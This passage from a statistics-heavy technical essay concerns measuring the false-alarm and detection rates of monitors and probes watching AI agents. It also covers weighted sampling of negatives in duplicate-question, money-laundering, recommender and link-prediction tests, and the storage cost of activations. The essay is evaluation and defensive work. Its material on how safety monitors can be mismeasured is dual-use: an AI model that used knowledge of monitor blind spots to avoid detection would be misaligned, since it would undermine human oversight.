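| Attempts | False alarms, 5% target | Detections, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detections, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 34 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 34 | 9 of 14 |
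| 3 | 2 of 55 | 6 of 31 | 7 of 55 | 23 of 31 |
| 5 | 1 of 66 | 3 of 33 | 8 of 66 | 22 of 33 |
| 10 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

At the 10% target, the false-alarm rate rises from 8.8% with one attempt to 20.0% with ten. This rise doesn't measure how false alarms accumulate across attempts, because Gao chose a new threshold for each number of attempts, which should have offset any accumulation. The samples are also small, so the 8.8% rate (three false alarms in 34 tasks) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 24%.

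Extra attempts may instead lower the detection rate. A task's highest safe score can only rise as attempts are added, so keeping the same false-positive target tends to require a higher threshold. At the 5% target, the text monitor's detection rate fell from 36% with one attempt to 5% with ten. The higher threshold may not account for the whole drop, because a task counts as positive once any of its attempts is unsafe, so the set of positive tasks also changed.

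Results from single attempts varied widely with the seed. When Gao used each of the ten seeds by itself, only four left enough calibration negatives to set a threshold for the 5% target. All ten left enough for the 10% target, but the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%.

Gao could probably measure the effect of leaving out attempts from the saved scores, by keeping one threshold and one list of tasks throughout.

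Ten attempts per task is also a choice made for the audit. At the same threshold, an agent that runs each task once would have a lower false-alarm rate, and one that retries twenty times could have a higher one. An agent that stops at the first alarm would need a separate test, because in a task with both safe and unsafe attempts, a correct alarm might end the task before a later safe attempt could cause a false one.

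The audit has a single author, and its evidence on agents is narrow. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests both use one layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covers one kind of attack in four small groups of tasks. Its 38 positive tasks were also fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. The formulas for repeated attempts don't depend on these choices of model and tasks or on the sample size, but the measured rates could be quite different for another agent.

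## Question pairs and bank transactions: weighting a sample of negatives

A random sample of whole rollouts gives the right false-positive rate on average, but the estimate is very noisy when false positives are rare. In the worked case of 5 false alarms in 10,000 rollouts, about 72% of samples of 625 rollouts contained none of them. Testers who have some idea which negatives cause false alarms can often get a less noisy estimate on the same budget by sampling those negatives more heavily and giving each one less weight. Two studies outside language-model monitoring do this, one with pairs of questions and the other with bank transfers.

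### Eight and a half billion question pairs

A question-and-answer site such as Quora may want to find questions that mean the same thing. A detector has to compare each new question with all the old ones, so nearly every pair it scores is unrelated. The public data set of Quora pairs, however, contains a large share of duplicates, and its compilers chose the non-duplicates by methods such as looking for questions on similar topics.

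In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) built a more realistic test set by pairing every test question with every other. This gave 8.5 billion pairs, of which 43,413 were duplicates, or about 1 in 190,000. The conventional test set uses the same questions and has the same duplicates, but only 60,575 non-duplicates.

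They trained four language models that were standard at the time and are tiny by today's standards. On the conventional test, the best had an F1 score of 80.2%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On all pairs, they measured average precision, which is the precision averaged over every level of recall as the threshold is lowered. No model scored above 2.4%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the F1 percentage, but precision was also low in the same test when the threshold was set to catch 20% of the duplicates, with the best model reaching 3.5%.

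A very low false-positive rate is enough to cause this. Catching 20% of the duplicates means catching about 8,700. At 3.5% precision, they come with about 239,000 false positives, or 28 per million non-duplicates. A random sample of 60,575 non-duplicates, as many as in the conventional test, would contain fewer than two of those false positives on average.

A false-positive rate is harder to measure when it is lower. Mussmann and colleagues trained another model on pairs selected in rounds, each time requesting labels for the pairs the current model was least certain about. It reached 60.2% precision at the same recall, which implies about 5,700 false positives, or 0.7 per million. A random sample of a million pairs would miss all of them about half the time.

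### A sample with no false positives

The researchers couldn't afford to score all 8.5 billion pairs with every model, but they needed the number of false positives to calculate precision. The obvious method is to score a random sample of the negatives and scale up the count. They explain why they rejected it with a round-number example. Suppose there are 10 billion negatives, the model wrongly flags 10,000 of them, and the testers score a million at random. The sample contains one false positive on average, and the chance that it contains none is

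$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10^6}\right)^{10^6} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 36.8\%.$$

Each false positive in the sample stands for 10,000 in the full set, so the possible estimates are far apart.

| False positives in the sample | Chance | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 20,000 |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 30,000 or more |

The estimates average 10,000, so the method is unbiased. But more than a third of the time the testers would report no false positives, and about a quarter of the time they would report at least twice the true number.

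The formula that gave 59 negatives as the minimum for a 5% limit also gives the limit for larger samples. If $m$ random negatives produce no false alarm, the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/m$. A sample of a million pairs with no false alarms could therefore still leave about 30,000 false positives among the 10 billion pairs.

Scaling up a random sample is common practice. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) caps the number of negatives to save memory, keeping $n$ of the $N$ it needs and counting each one as $N/n$. This gives an unbiased false-positive count, as the paper notes. The paper also claims that the resulting metrics are "statistically indistinguishable" from those of the full sample, which can't be true at very low rates. In the example above, the full sample gives a count of 10,000 every time, while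 the capped sample gives zero more than a third of the time.

### Scoring the likely false positives in full

Mussmann and colleagues expected most false positives to be pairs of questions that look alike. They used an existing language model to turn each question into a vector, found the pairs whose vectors were close together, and scored all of these "nearby" negatives, 12.8 million in the Quora test. Then they scored a random sample of the remaining negatives. If $F_{\text{near}}$ and $F_{\text{rand}}$ are the false positives in the two sets, and the random set contains $n$ of the $N$ remaining negatives, their estimate is

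$$\widehat{FP} = F_{\text{near}} + \frac{N}{n}\,F_{\text{rand}}.$$

This is a form of importance sampling, which draws more heavily from the cases that most affect the result and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

The earlier example of 10 billion negatives with 10,000 false positives shows how much this helps. Suppose the testers can score 20 million pairs and choose 10 million nearby pairs and a random sample of 10 million from the rest. A false positive among the nearby pairs counts as 1, and one in the random sample counts as 999. The table shows how the typical error depends on where the false positives are.

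| Design | False positives among the nearby pairs | Typical error in the estimated 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby pairs plus random sample | 9,900 | 320 |
| Nearby pairs plus random sample | 5,000 | 2,230 |
| Nearby pairs plus random sample | 0 | 3,160 |
| Random sample of all pairs | any number | 2,230 |

The estimate averages 10,000 in every row, so a bad guess about where the false positives are makes it noisier but doesn't bias it. If the nearby pairs contain nearly all the false positives, the estimate's error shrinks to a seventh. If they contain half, the testers gain nothing, and if they contain none, half the budget is wasted.

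A random sample with no false positives is still a problem, though a smaller one. When the researchers hand-checked their best model's errors on development data, none were apparent false positives from the random set. In the round-number example, even if 10 million random pairs contained no false positives, there could still be about 3,000 in the rest.

The hand check also showed that some of the labels were wrong. The researchers had counted any pair not marked as a duplicate, directly or through a chain of other duplicates, as a negative. Among 50 nearby pairs that their best model had apparently flagged in error, only 32% were real errors. The rest were unlabelled duplicates. Correcting for this raised the model's estimated precision at 20% recall from 55.1% to 79.3%. The negatives most likely to trigger a detector are also the most likely to be unlabelled positives, so testers who sample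 them heavily need to check their labels.

### Why the weighted count is unbiased

Scoring one group in full and sampling another is a special case of a more general method. Let $z_i = 1$ if the detector alarms on negative $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so that the true number of false positives is $T = \sum_i z_i$. The testers include negative $i$ in their sample $S$ with probability $\pi_i$, its inclusion probability, and count each alarm as $1/\pi_i$:

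$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Negative $i$ contributes $z_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so

$$E[\hat T] = \sum_i \pi_i \cdot \frac{z_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i z_i = T.$$

Dividing $\hat T$ by the known number of negatives gives an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate. This is the inverse-probability weighting from the worked case, also called Horvitz-Thompson weighting after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The proof holds however the alarms are distributed, even if the testers don't select negatives independently of one another.

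The choice of probabilities affects only the scatter. If the testers do select each negative independently, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat T) = \sum_i z_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i},$$

so a false positive with a 1 in 2 chance of selection adds 1 to the variance, and one with a 1 in 72 chance adds 71. For a fixed sample size, the variance is lowest on average when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the probability that negative $i$ is a false positive. If one negative is 100 times as likely as another to be a false positive, it should have ten times the chance of selection.

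Suppose the testers apply this method to the 10,000 rollouts with 5 false alarms. A keyword search finds 1,000 that mention computer security, and the testers suspect that these cause most of the false alarms. They can still score only 625 rollouts in full. They take 500 of the 1,000, so each counts as 2, and 125 of the other 9,000, so each counts as 72.

If all five false alarms are in the keyword group, the typical error falls from 8.7 false alarms to 2.2. If one of the five is outside it, the typical error is 8.7, the same as for a plain random sample. The sample usually misses that one rollout, and when it includes it, the rollout counts as 72 false alarms. The testers relied too heavily on the keywords. With four false alarms in 1,000 rollouts and one in 9,000, a rollout in the keyword group is 36 times as likely to cause a false alarm, so it should have six times the chance of selection.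 Taking 250 rollouts from the keyword group and 375 from the rest does this and lowers the typical error to 5.9.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general form of the square-root rule. Their method starts from the classifier's scores and updates the selection probabilities as labels come in. They tested it on 53,753 pairs of product listings, with about one match per thousand non-matches. For the same number of labels, the mean squared error of the F1 estimate was at least ten times higher with uniform sampling than with the methods that favoured informative pairs.

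Pinterest uses a similar design every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest is looking for rare positives rather than false positives, but the arithmetic is the same. For the same number of labels, this method found between 6 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone.

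In simulations of the design, making the risk score worse at telling violating posts from acceptable ones moved the average estimate by less than 0.3% but made the confidence interval up to 63% wider. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power, which relies on the score too much, gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself.

### A million bank transactions

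In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) applied inverse-probability weighting to money-laundering detection. They wanted to test language models on AMLworld, a synthetic set of bank transfers. Each transfer needs its own prompt describing the surrounding accounts and payments, and HI-Small, the version of the test with more crime, has 1,015,669 transfers. Only 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit, so a random sample of a few thousand would contain four or five illicit transfers.

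They kept all 1,251 illicit transfers and chose twice as many benign ones. To find benign transfers that detectors were likely to flag, they averaged the scores of three conventional machine-learning models. They kept all 363 benign transfers with an average score of at least 0.40, divided the rest into three groups by how close the score was to 0.5, and drew 713 at random from each group. The groups contain between 334,638 and 344,779 transfers, so each transfer drawn from them represents roughly 470 to 480. The final test has 3,753 transfers, and the full one has 271 times as many.

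One of the three scoring models was trained on part of the test data. That would spoil a comparison between detectors, but it doesn't bias the weighted counts, because the researchers know each transfer's chance of selection regardless of how good the scores are.

Weighting greatly lowers the measured precision. A detector that flags everything has 33.3% precision on the 3,753 transfers if each counts once, because a third of them are illicit. With the weights, its precision is 0.123%, the same as on the full test. The researchers ran seven language models, each with two kinds of prompt. The models' F1 scores ranged from 40.7% to 50.6% without weights and from 0.230% to 0.253% with them, while flagging everything has a weighted F1 score of 0.246%. The prompts may partly explain the models' low scores, since none marked which transfer the model should judge and 324 didn't include that transfer.

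### Precision and F1 are ratios

The proof covers counts, but precision is a ratio of counts. Since the researchers kept every illicit transfer, they know the number of true positives $TP$ exactly, and only the number of false positives is an estimate:

$$\hat P = \frac{TP}{TP + \widehat{FP}}.$$

The average of this ratio is not the ratio at the average count, because underestimating the false positives raises precision by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Take the question pairs again, with 10,000 false positives and a random sample of a million, and suppose the model also catches 10,000 duplicates. Its true precision is 50%. If the sample contains $k$ false positives, the estimated precision is $1/(1+k)$, so it is 100% for an empty sample, 50% for one false positive and 33% for two. The average is

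$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}\cdot\frac{1}{1+k} = 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63.2\%.$$

So the estimated precision is 13 points too high on average, although the false-positive count is unbiased. With a sample a hundred times larger, the estimated precision would average 50.1%. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that under mild conditions such estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows. F1 has the same bias. Recall is unbiased in the AMLworld test because it depends only on the illicit transfers, which are all present. The false-positive rate is also unbiased if the testers know the total number of negatives. If they have to estimate that number, the rate becomes a ratio of two estimates and can be biased too.

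To measure the errors in practice, Nitarach and colleagues ran a separate check on two conventional detectors, XGBoost and LightGBM, for which they had scores on every transfer. They used one detector's scores to choose the benign transfers and then estimated the other's F1, drawing 500 samples for each combination. They compared these estimates with ones from a uniform sample of benign transfers, also weighted. LI-Small is a second version of the test with fewer illicit transfers.

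| Test and detector | Typical F1 error, by difficulty | Typical F1 error, uniform | Interval width, by difficulty | Interval width, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Small, XGBoost | 0.00 points | 6.76 points | 55.0 points | 40.3 points |
| HI-Small, LightGBM | 1.59 | 7.41 | 53.2 | 40.4 |
| LI-Small, XGBoost | 0.64 | 4.44 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| LI-Small, LightGBM | 2.58 | 6.02 | 27.3 | 27.1 |

Choosing transfers by difficulty reduced the typical F1 error from 4.44–7.41 points to 0.00–2.58 points. The error was 0.00 for XGBoost because all its false alarms were on benign transfers that LightGBM had also scored highly. The sample contains every one of those transfers, so each false alarm counts once and their total is exact rather than estimated.

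Yet the 95% confidence intervals are between 27 and 55 points wide, no narrower than those for uniform sampling. They are wide because, again, a sample with no false alarms can't rule out a low false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags none of the 713 transfers drawn from one of the large groups. The paper's intervals cover three groups and five training runs at once, so each limit may be wrong only one time in 600. With limits that strict, up to 0.9% of the group could still be false alarms, which is about 3,000 transfers, or 9,000 across the three groups. XGBoost caught about 720 illicit transfers and raised about 160 false alarms. Another 9,000 false alarms would lower its F1 from 67.7% to about 13%, which accounts for nearly all of the 55 points.

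The small errors and the wide intervals are both correct. The errors are small because XGBoost and LightGBM are closely related methods and used the same input features, which makes each a good guide to the other's mistakes. A language model might make mistakes on transfers that neither would flag, so the interval is the safer guide for a detector of an unfamiliar kind.

The error in F1 also understates the error in precision. In a larger test on LI-Small, with four benign transfers for every illicit one, LightGBM's typical error was 2.2 points in F1 but 10.2 points in precision. With uniform sampling, it was 4.9 points in F1 and 43.2 in precision.

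### Discarding negatives that are already scored

Some testers instead drop negatives until the share of positives in their test set matches that in real traffic. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that this only adds noise.

They used an image classifier to pick out pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, from the ImageNet validation set, where 1 picture in 1,000 shows one. They wanted the classifier's precision for a setting in which 1 in 100 does. One way to get it is to discard nine tenths of the other pictures. The other way is to keep everything, measure the true-positive rate $TPR$ and the false-positive rate $FPR$, and calculate the precision for any share of positives $\eta$:

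$$P(\eta) = \frac{TPR\cdot\eta}{TPR\cdot\eta + FPR\cdot(1-\eta)}.$$

They drew 30 random subsets of 5,000 pictures and plotted precision against recall for each. The curves varied considerably around the curve for the full set.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the full set has 50 agamas and 49,950 other pictures, and the classifier catches 40 agamas and wrongly flags 50 other pictures. The formula gives a precision of 89% for a setting with 1 agama in 100. Discarding leaves 4,950 other pictures, which include about 5 of the 50 false positives, give or take 2. The precision would be 93% with three false positives and 85% with seven.

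The formula amounts to weighting each negative by about a tenth. Discarding nine in ten negatives has the same effect on average but throws away most of the evidence about false positives. With the question pairs and the bank transfers, testers had to accept some noise because it wasn't practical to score everything. Here they already have the scores and gain nothing by dropping them.

### What the weights require

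Inverse-probability weighting works only if every negative has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the testers score each selected unit whole.

Testers who draw their own sample know each item's chance of being included, but those who inherit a selected set have to estimate these chances, which may not work well. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Such tests often keep only the problems the model solved. The researchers estimated the chance of a correct answer from the number of steps in a problem and weighted the solved problems accordingly. The weighted estimate was 56.4%, compared with 50.7% over all problems. Weighting removed only 23% of the error, and a more flexible estimate of the chances removed 34%. Problems with the same number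 of steps presumably differ in other ways that affect both the answer and the reasoning.

A first-token cap breaks the rule that every selection probability must be above zero. If the testers keep only the first 512 tokens, token 700 can never be selected, and no weight can correct for this because $1/\pi_i$ would require dividing by zero. Suppose 5% of the rollouts in one collection have an alarming token, always after token 512, and a second collection has the same first 512 tokens but no alarming tokens. The capped scores are identical, so any formula based on them gives the same answer for both collections, although the true any-alarm rates are 5% and zero.

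In the AMLworld test, Nitarach and colleagues scored each transfer whole by describing its surroundings from the full payment network, not just from the 3,753 transfers they had selected. If they had deleted the other transfers first, an account that sent money to forty others might have appeared to send it to only one, and the model might have given a different answer. The proof requires $z_i$ to be the same whichever other negatives are in the sample.

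Weighting by selection probability doesn't correct the any-alarm rate when the cap keeps random tokens. The per-token rate is unbiased because each token has a known chance of selection, 1 in 16 in the worked case. But for the any-alarm rate, $z_i$ is whether the whole rollout contains an alarm, and the testers see only the tokens they kept. Every rollout is in the test, so $\pi_i = 1$ and weighting leaves the measured rate at 3.2% instead of 5%. Counting each of the 322 rollouts with a surviving alarm as 16 gives 51.5%, because that weight is right only if every alarming rollout has exactly one alarming token. The correction that works for any number of alarming tokens is the very unstable one from the worked case. If the testers instead draw one rollout in sixteen at random and score all its tokens, they know $z_i$ for each rollout they draw, and counting each rollout with an alarm as 16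 gives 5% on average.

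## Recommendation and link prediction: ranking against sampled negatives

Researchers who build recommender systems have argued for years about testing on a sample of negatives. A recommender scores items in a catalogue, such as films or products, and shows each user the ones with the highest scores. To test it, researchers hide one item that the user chose and check how high the recommender ranks it against other items, which they treat as wrong answers, or negatives.

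Ranking the whole catalogue for every user can be slow, so many researchers rank the held-out item against a small random sample of negatives. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) lists papers that used 100 negatives for catalogues of between 4,000 and 2 million items. Such a test makes every recommender look better than it is, and it can also rank a worse recommender above a better one.

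### From rank 101 to rank 2

Let $s^*$ be the hidden item's score and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ the scores of the wrong items. The hidden item's rank is one plus the number of wrong items that outscore it:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_j > s^*].$$

Each term in the sum is 0 or 1, so dropping wrong items can only improve the rank or leave it unchanged. This is the subset argument from the worked case, with $s^*$ as the threshold and each higher-scoring wrong item as an alarm. The share of users whose hidden item doesn't rank first is an any-alarm rate, and sampling 100 wrong items per user has the same effect on it as a cap of 100 random tokens per rollout.

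Suppose there are 10,000 wrong items and 100 of them outscore the hidden one, which therefore ranks 101st. A random 100 of the wrong items contain on average

$$100 \times \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1$$

that outscores it, so its average rank in the sample is 2. In 36% of samples it comes first.

Two common metrics show how much this matters. Recall@10 is the share of users whose hidden item makes the top ten. An item ranked 101st never does, but in the sampled test it practically always does. The reciprocal rank is $1/r$, here 0.0099. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, give its exact average when testers draw $K$ wrong items from a catalogue of $n$ items, including the hidden one:

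$$\frac{\binom{n}{K+1}-\binom{n-r}{K+1}}{r\binom{n-1}{K}}.$$

For $n = 10{,}001$, $r = 101$ and $K = 100$ this is 0.63, about 64 times the true value.

The share of wrong items that outscore the hidden item is 1% in the catalogue and averages 1% in the sample. This share is the false-positive rate at the threshold $s^*$, and the user's AUC is one minus this share. The sampled AUC is therefore unbiased, although the sampled recall and reciprocal rank are far too high.

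### How the worst recommender comes out best

Sampling can inflate some recommenders' results more than others, which makes the results unreliable for comparisons. Krichene and Rendle show this with an invented example in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*. Three recommenders each rank five hidden items in a catalogue of 10,000, first against the whole catalogue and then against 99 random wrong items. With one hidden item per user, average precision equals the average reciprocal rank.

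| Recommender | True ranks | Average precision, full | Average precision, sampled | Recall@10, full | Recall@10, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 20% | 57% |

Only C puts a hidden item in the top ten, and its true average precision is ten times that of the others, but it has the lowest average precision of the three in the sampled test. On the full catalogue, an item at rank 2 contributes 50 times as much to average precision as an item at rank 100. In the sampled test it contributes only about 1.6 times as much, because the sample often contains no competitor that ranks above the 100th item. A gets this inflated credit for all five items.

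The extreme case is a sample of one wrong item. If a share $p$ of the wrong items outscore the hidden one, its rank is 2 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. A metric $M$ then averages

$$(1-p)\,M(1) + p\,M(2),$$

which depends on the recommender only through $p$. Any metric that prefers rank 1 to rank 2 therefore orders recommenders by AUC. Small samples in general reward a recommender for avoiding terrible ranks, while users care about the top of the list.

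Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with three real recommenders and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. The recommender with the worst recall@10 and average precision over the full catalogue scored best on both with 100 sampled films. It rarely ranked a hidden film very low. The true best performer had the strongest top ten, but it ranked the hidden films of more than 1,600 users near the bottom. The results barely varied between samples, so repeating the test with new ones would not have exposed the mistake.

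Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, found that sampling could reverse the order of two models on records of shopping sessions. On one data set, a model beat another by 8.1% in recall@20 over the full catalogue but lost to it by 4.7% with 100 sampled items. On a larger data set, a 49.5% lead in recall@1 became a 1.6% deficit under sampling.

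They explain that sampling compares models further down the ranked list. The first data set has 10,868 items, so making the top 20 against 100 sampled items is roughly like making the top 2,000 in the full catalogue. The second has 172,756 items, and one that ranks about 1,200th in the full catalogue has an even chance of ranking first against 100 sampled items. The model that is better at filling the top 2,000 may well not be the one that is better at filling the top 20.

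### Correcting a sampled rank

The simplest correction that Krichene and Rendle propose scales the sampled rank $\tilde r$ back up before applying the metric. With $m$ sampled wrong items, the estimate is

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{m}.$$

In the example of rank 101, this estimate is 1 for 36% of samples, 101 for 37%, 201 for 19% and higher for the rest. Its average is 101, so the estimated rank is unbiased, with a typical error of 99 places. But its reciprocal averages 0.37, which is better than 0.63 but still 37 times too high. Samples with an estimated rank of 1 cause nearly all of this error. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025), which considers the same estimate for training recommenders, objects that it can take only widely spaced values. Here the values are 100 places apart, so the estimate can't distinguish rank 5 from rank 50.

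A second approach gives up on estimating the rank and instead picks a value $\hat M(k)$ to award for each possible sampled rank $k$. The values minimise

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} \Big( \big(E[\hat M(\tilde r)\mid r]-M(r)\big)^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat M(\tilde r)\mid r] \Big),$$

where the first term is the squared bias at true rank $r$ and $\gamma$ sets how much the variance matters. With a low $\gamma$ the bias is small but the values swing up and down from one sampled rank to the next. The unbiased correction for alarming tokens did this too, and much more violently.

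The compromise worked fairly well on MovieLens. With $\gamma = 0.1$, Krichene and Rendle put each pair of recommenders in the right order in more than 90% of repetitions, except for one difficult comparison on average precision. The method needed fewer than 60 sampled films to put the two weaker recommenders in the right order on average, while the uncorrected metric needed more than 1,000, about a third of the catalogue. The 2024 dissertation *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* considers this the only competitive method among Krichene and Rendle's, though simply scaling up the rank also beat the uncorrected metric in every comparison the pair ran.

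They still advise against sampling wherever researchers can avoid it, because even the corrected metrics keep some bias.

### Cost and harder negatives

The main argument for sampling, that it saves computing time, is weak for many public data sets. Hidasi and Czapp ranked 172,756 items for each of 887,369 test cases, about 153 billion scores, in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. The model they used was fast, but a model tested by Yu and Ha took about 5 milliseconds to score some 900 candidates. If that time grew in proportion to the number of candidates, scoring a catalogue of a million items would take about six seconds per prediction, or 16 hours for 10,000 predictions.

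Even then, Hidasi and Czapp recommend sampling users instead of items. Ranking 100 wrong items for each of 100,000 users takes 10 million scores, and so does ranking all 10,000 wrong items for each of 1,000 users. The second test is unbiased for the same reason that a sample of whole rollouts is. If recall@10 were 20%, the estimate's standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the test might not distinguish two recommenders with similar recall, but it wouldn't systematically rank the worse one higher.

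Other researchers keep the sample small but include harder negatives. *REPREC* (2026) uses 200 negatives per user, some random and some popular. The stated reason is that popular items are plausible candidates for anyone, so including them makes the test more realistic than a purely random sample would.

Harder negatives bring the scores closer to the full-catalogue values, but they don't reliably put the models in the right order. Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, compared four models on five data sets, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons. With 100 random negatives, 10 of these came out in the wrong order. With 100 negatives chosen by popularity, 14 did, about as many as chance would give. They also found no safe sample size. On one data set of beauty products, the order was still changing when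 the sample held almost half the catalogue.

Popularity sampling also changes which ranking scores best. Yu and Ha prove that if a user chooses item $v$ with probability $p(v)$ and the sampler draws it with probability $q(v)$, the best strategy is to rank items by $p(v)/q(v)$. Suppose a blockbuster has a 10% chance of being the user's next film and makes up 5% of the sampler's draws, while an obscure film has a 2% chance and makes up 0.1%. The blockbuster should rank higher, but its ratio is 2 and the obscure film's is 20. A model can therefore score better by ranking popular films lower, since they are often on the list only because the sampler drew them. With uniform sampling, $q$ is constant, so the correct ranking scores best, but the test can still put imperfect models in the wrong order.

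Ranking against the full catalogue is also imperfect. Dallmann and colleagues point out that it counts as irrelevant everything the user hasn't rated, including films they would have loved.

Papers in 2026 use both full ranking and sampled negatives. *Candidate-dependent residual routing trades top-of-list accuracy for recall in sequential recommendation* (2026), an October paper on a cosmetics shop, cites Krichene and Rendle and ranks all 40,749 items, while *REPREC* still samples. Yu and Ha say sampled negatives remain common in predicting a user's next interaction on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. When they compared rankings from 20 random negatives with rankings from the full catalogue, 4 of 60 pairs of models changed order, in three of the four data sets. Some of these pairs were so close that three training runs per model can't show which is better. The risk from sampling is greatest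 for the small improvements that new papers tend to report.

### One false-positive rate and two average precisions

Link prediction means predicting which pairs in a network are connected, for example which scientific papers cite each other. Nearly all pairs are unconnected, so researchers often test on all the true links and an equal number of random unlinked pairs. In *Link Prediction without Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Silva and colleagues (2023) illustrate how this affects the evaluation of a bad model, using an imaginary network with 100,000 true links and 99.9 million unlinked pairs. The model scores 1 million of the unlinked pairs above every true link.

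| | All negatives | 100,000 random negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives above every true link | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| False-positive rate when catching every link | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision when catching every link | 9% | 99% |
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The false-positive rate is not only right on average but precise, with a typical error of 0.03 percentage points. Average precision goes wrong because it compares the number of true links with the number of false positives, and the sample keeps all of the former and a thousandth of the latter. With $P$ true links below $F$ false positives, the $k$-th true link has precision $k/(k+F)$, so the average precision is

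$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{k+F} \approx 1-\frac{F}{P}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{P}{F}\right).$$

This gives 0.05 for $F = 1{,}000{,}000$ and 0.95 for $F = 1{,}000$. Uniformly sampling whole negatives leaves one metric unbiased but badly distorts another computed from the same scores.

Inverse-probability weighting easily corrects the error here. Counting each sampled negative as 999 brings the average precision back to about 0.05. This works much better than it did for the recommenders because all the links share one ranked list, and the sample contains about 1,000 of that list's false positives. In the rank-101 example, each user had a separate list with about one sampled competitor above the hidden item.

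Scoring every pair can be impractical for slow models. Some of the neural networks that Huang and colleagues tried would have needed more than 1,000 hours for a single run. The ones they could test on all pairs had often scored above 90% on both AUC and average precision in balanced tests, but their average precision on all pairs was between 0.2% and 12%. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which did best in the all-pairs test, but simple older formulas also beat most of the neural networks.

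Even an unbiased AUC can be high when average precision is very low. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, one neural network had an AUC of 92.6% but an average precision of 0.8%. An older method based on random walks had a lower AUC, 75.4%, but three times the average precision.

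## Stored activations: what reading every token costs

Recommender researchers sample negatives mainly to save computing time. People who test probes also cap tokens to save disk space, because activations are far larger than the text they come from. For the 10,000 harmless rollouts in the worked case, one layer's activations take up 671 GB, and a 512-token cap cuts this to 42 GB. But the false-positive rate depends only on the probe's scores, so testers who compute the scores while the model runs can cover every token and store as little as 40 KB.

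### From tokens to gigabytes

The space that activations take up is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{layers} \times \text{bytes per number},$$

where the width is how many numbers each activation contains. The 10,000 rollouts have 81.92 million tokens. With a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, each activation takes 8 KiB (8,192 bytes). Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give this size for Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The text itself takes only 328 MB at 4 bytes per token, about a two-thousandth of the space for one layer of activations.

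The table shows how long it takes to read the activations back at 200 MB per second, roughly the speed of a hard disk, and at 2 GB per second, which a solid-state drive can reach.

| Stored activations | Size | At 200 MB per second | At 2 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens, one layer | 42 GB | 3.5 minutes | 21 seconds |
| All tokens, one layer | 671 GB | 56 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
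| All tokens, all 32 layers | 21.5 TB | 30 hours | 3 hours |

Waiting 56 minutes for one test is tolerable. A researcher who tries 50 probes one after another, rereading the files for each, would wait about 47 hours when reading every token and 3 hours with the cap. Understandably, people cap tokens while developing a probe.

Very long inputs make the problem worse. At 8 KiB per activation, a 900,000-token prompt takes 7.4 GB for one layer, and 812 such prompts take about 6 TB. Google doesn't publish the width of Gemini's activations, so the real figure for its long test prompts could be quite different. But Kramár and colleagues report that this test set didn't fit on one node of TPUs, Google's AI chips.

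### Scoring while the model runs

Scoring one token with a linear probe takes about 8,192 arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation. Processing the same token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion. Testers who are already running the model can therefore score every token with almost no extra computation and discard each activation immediately.

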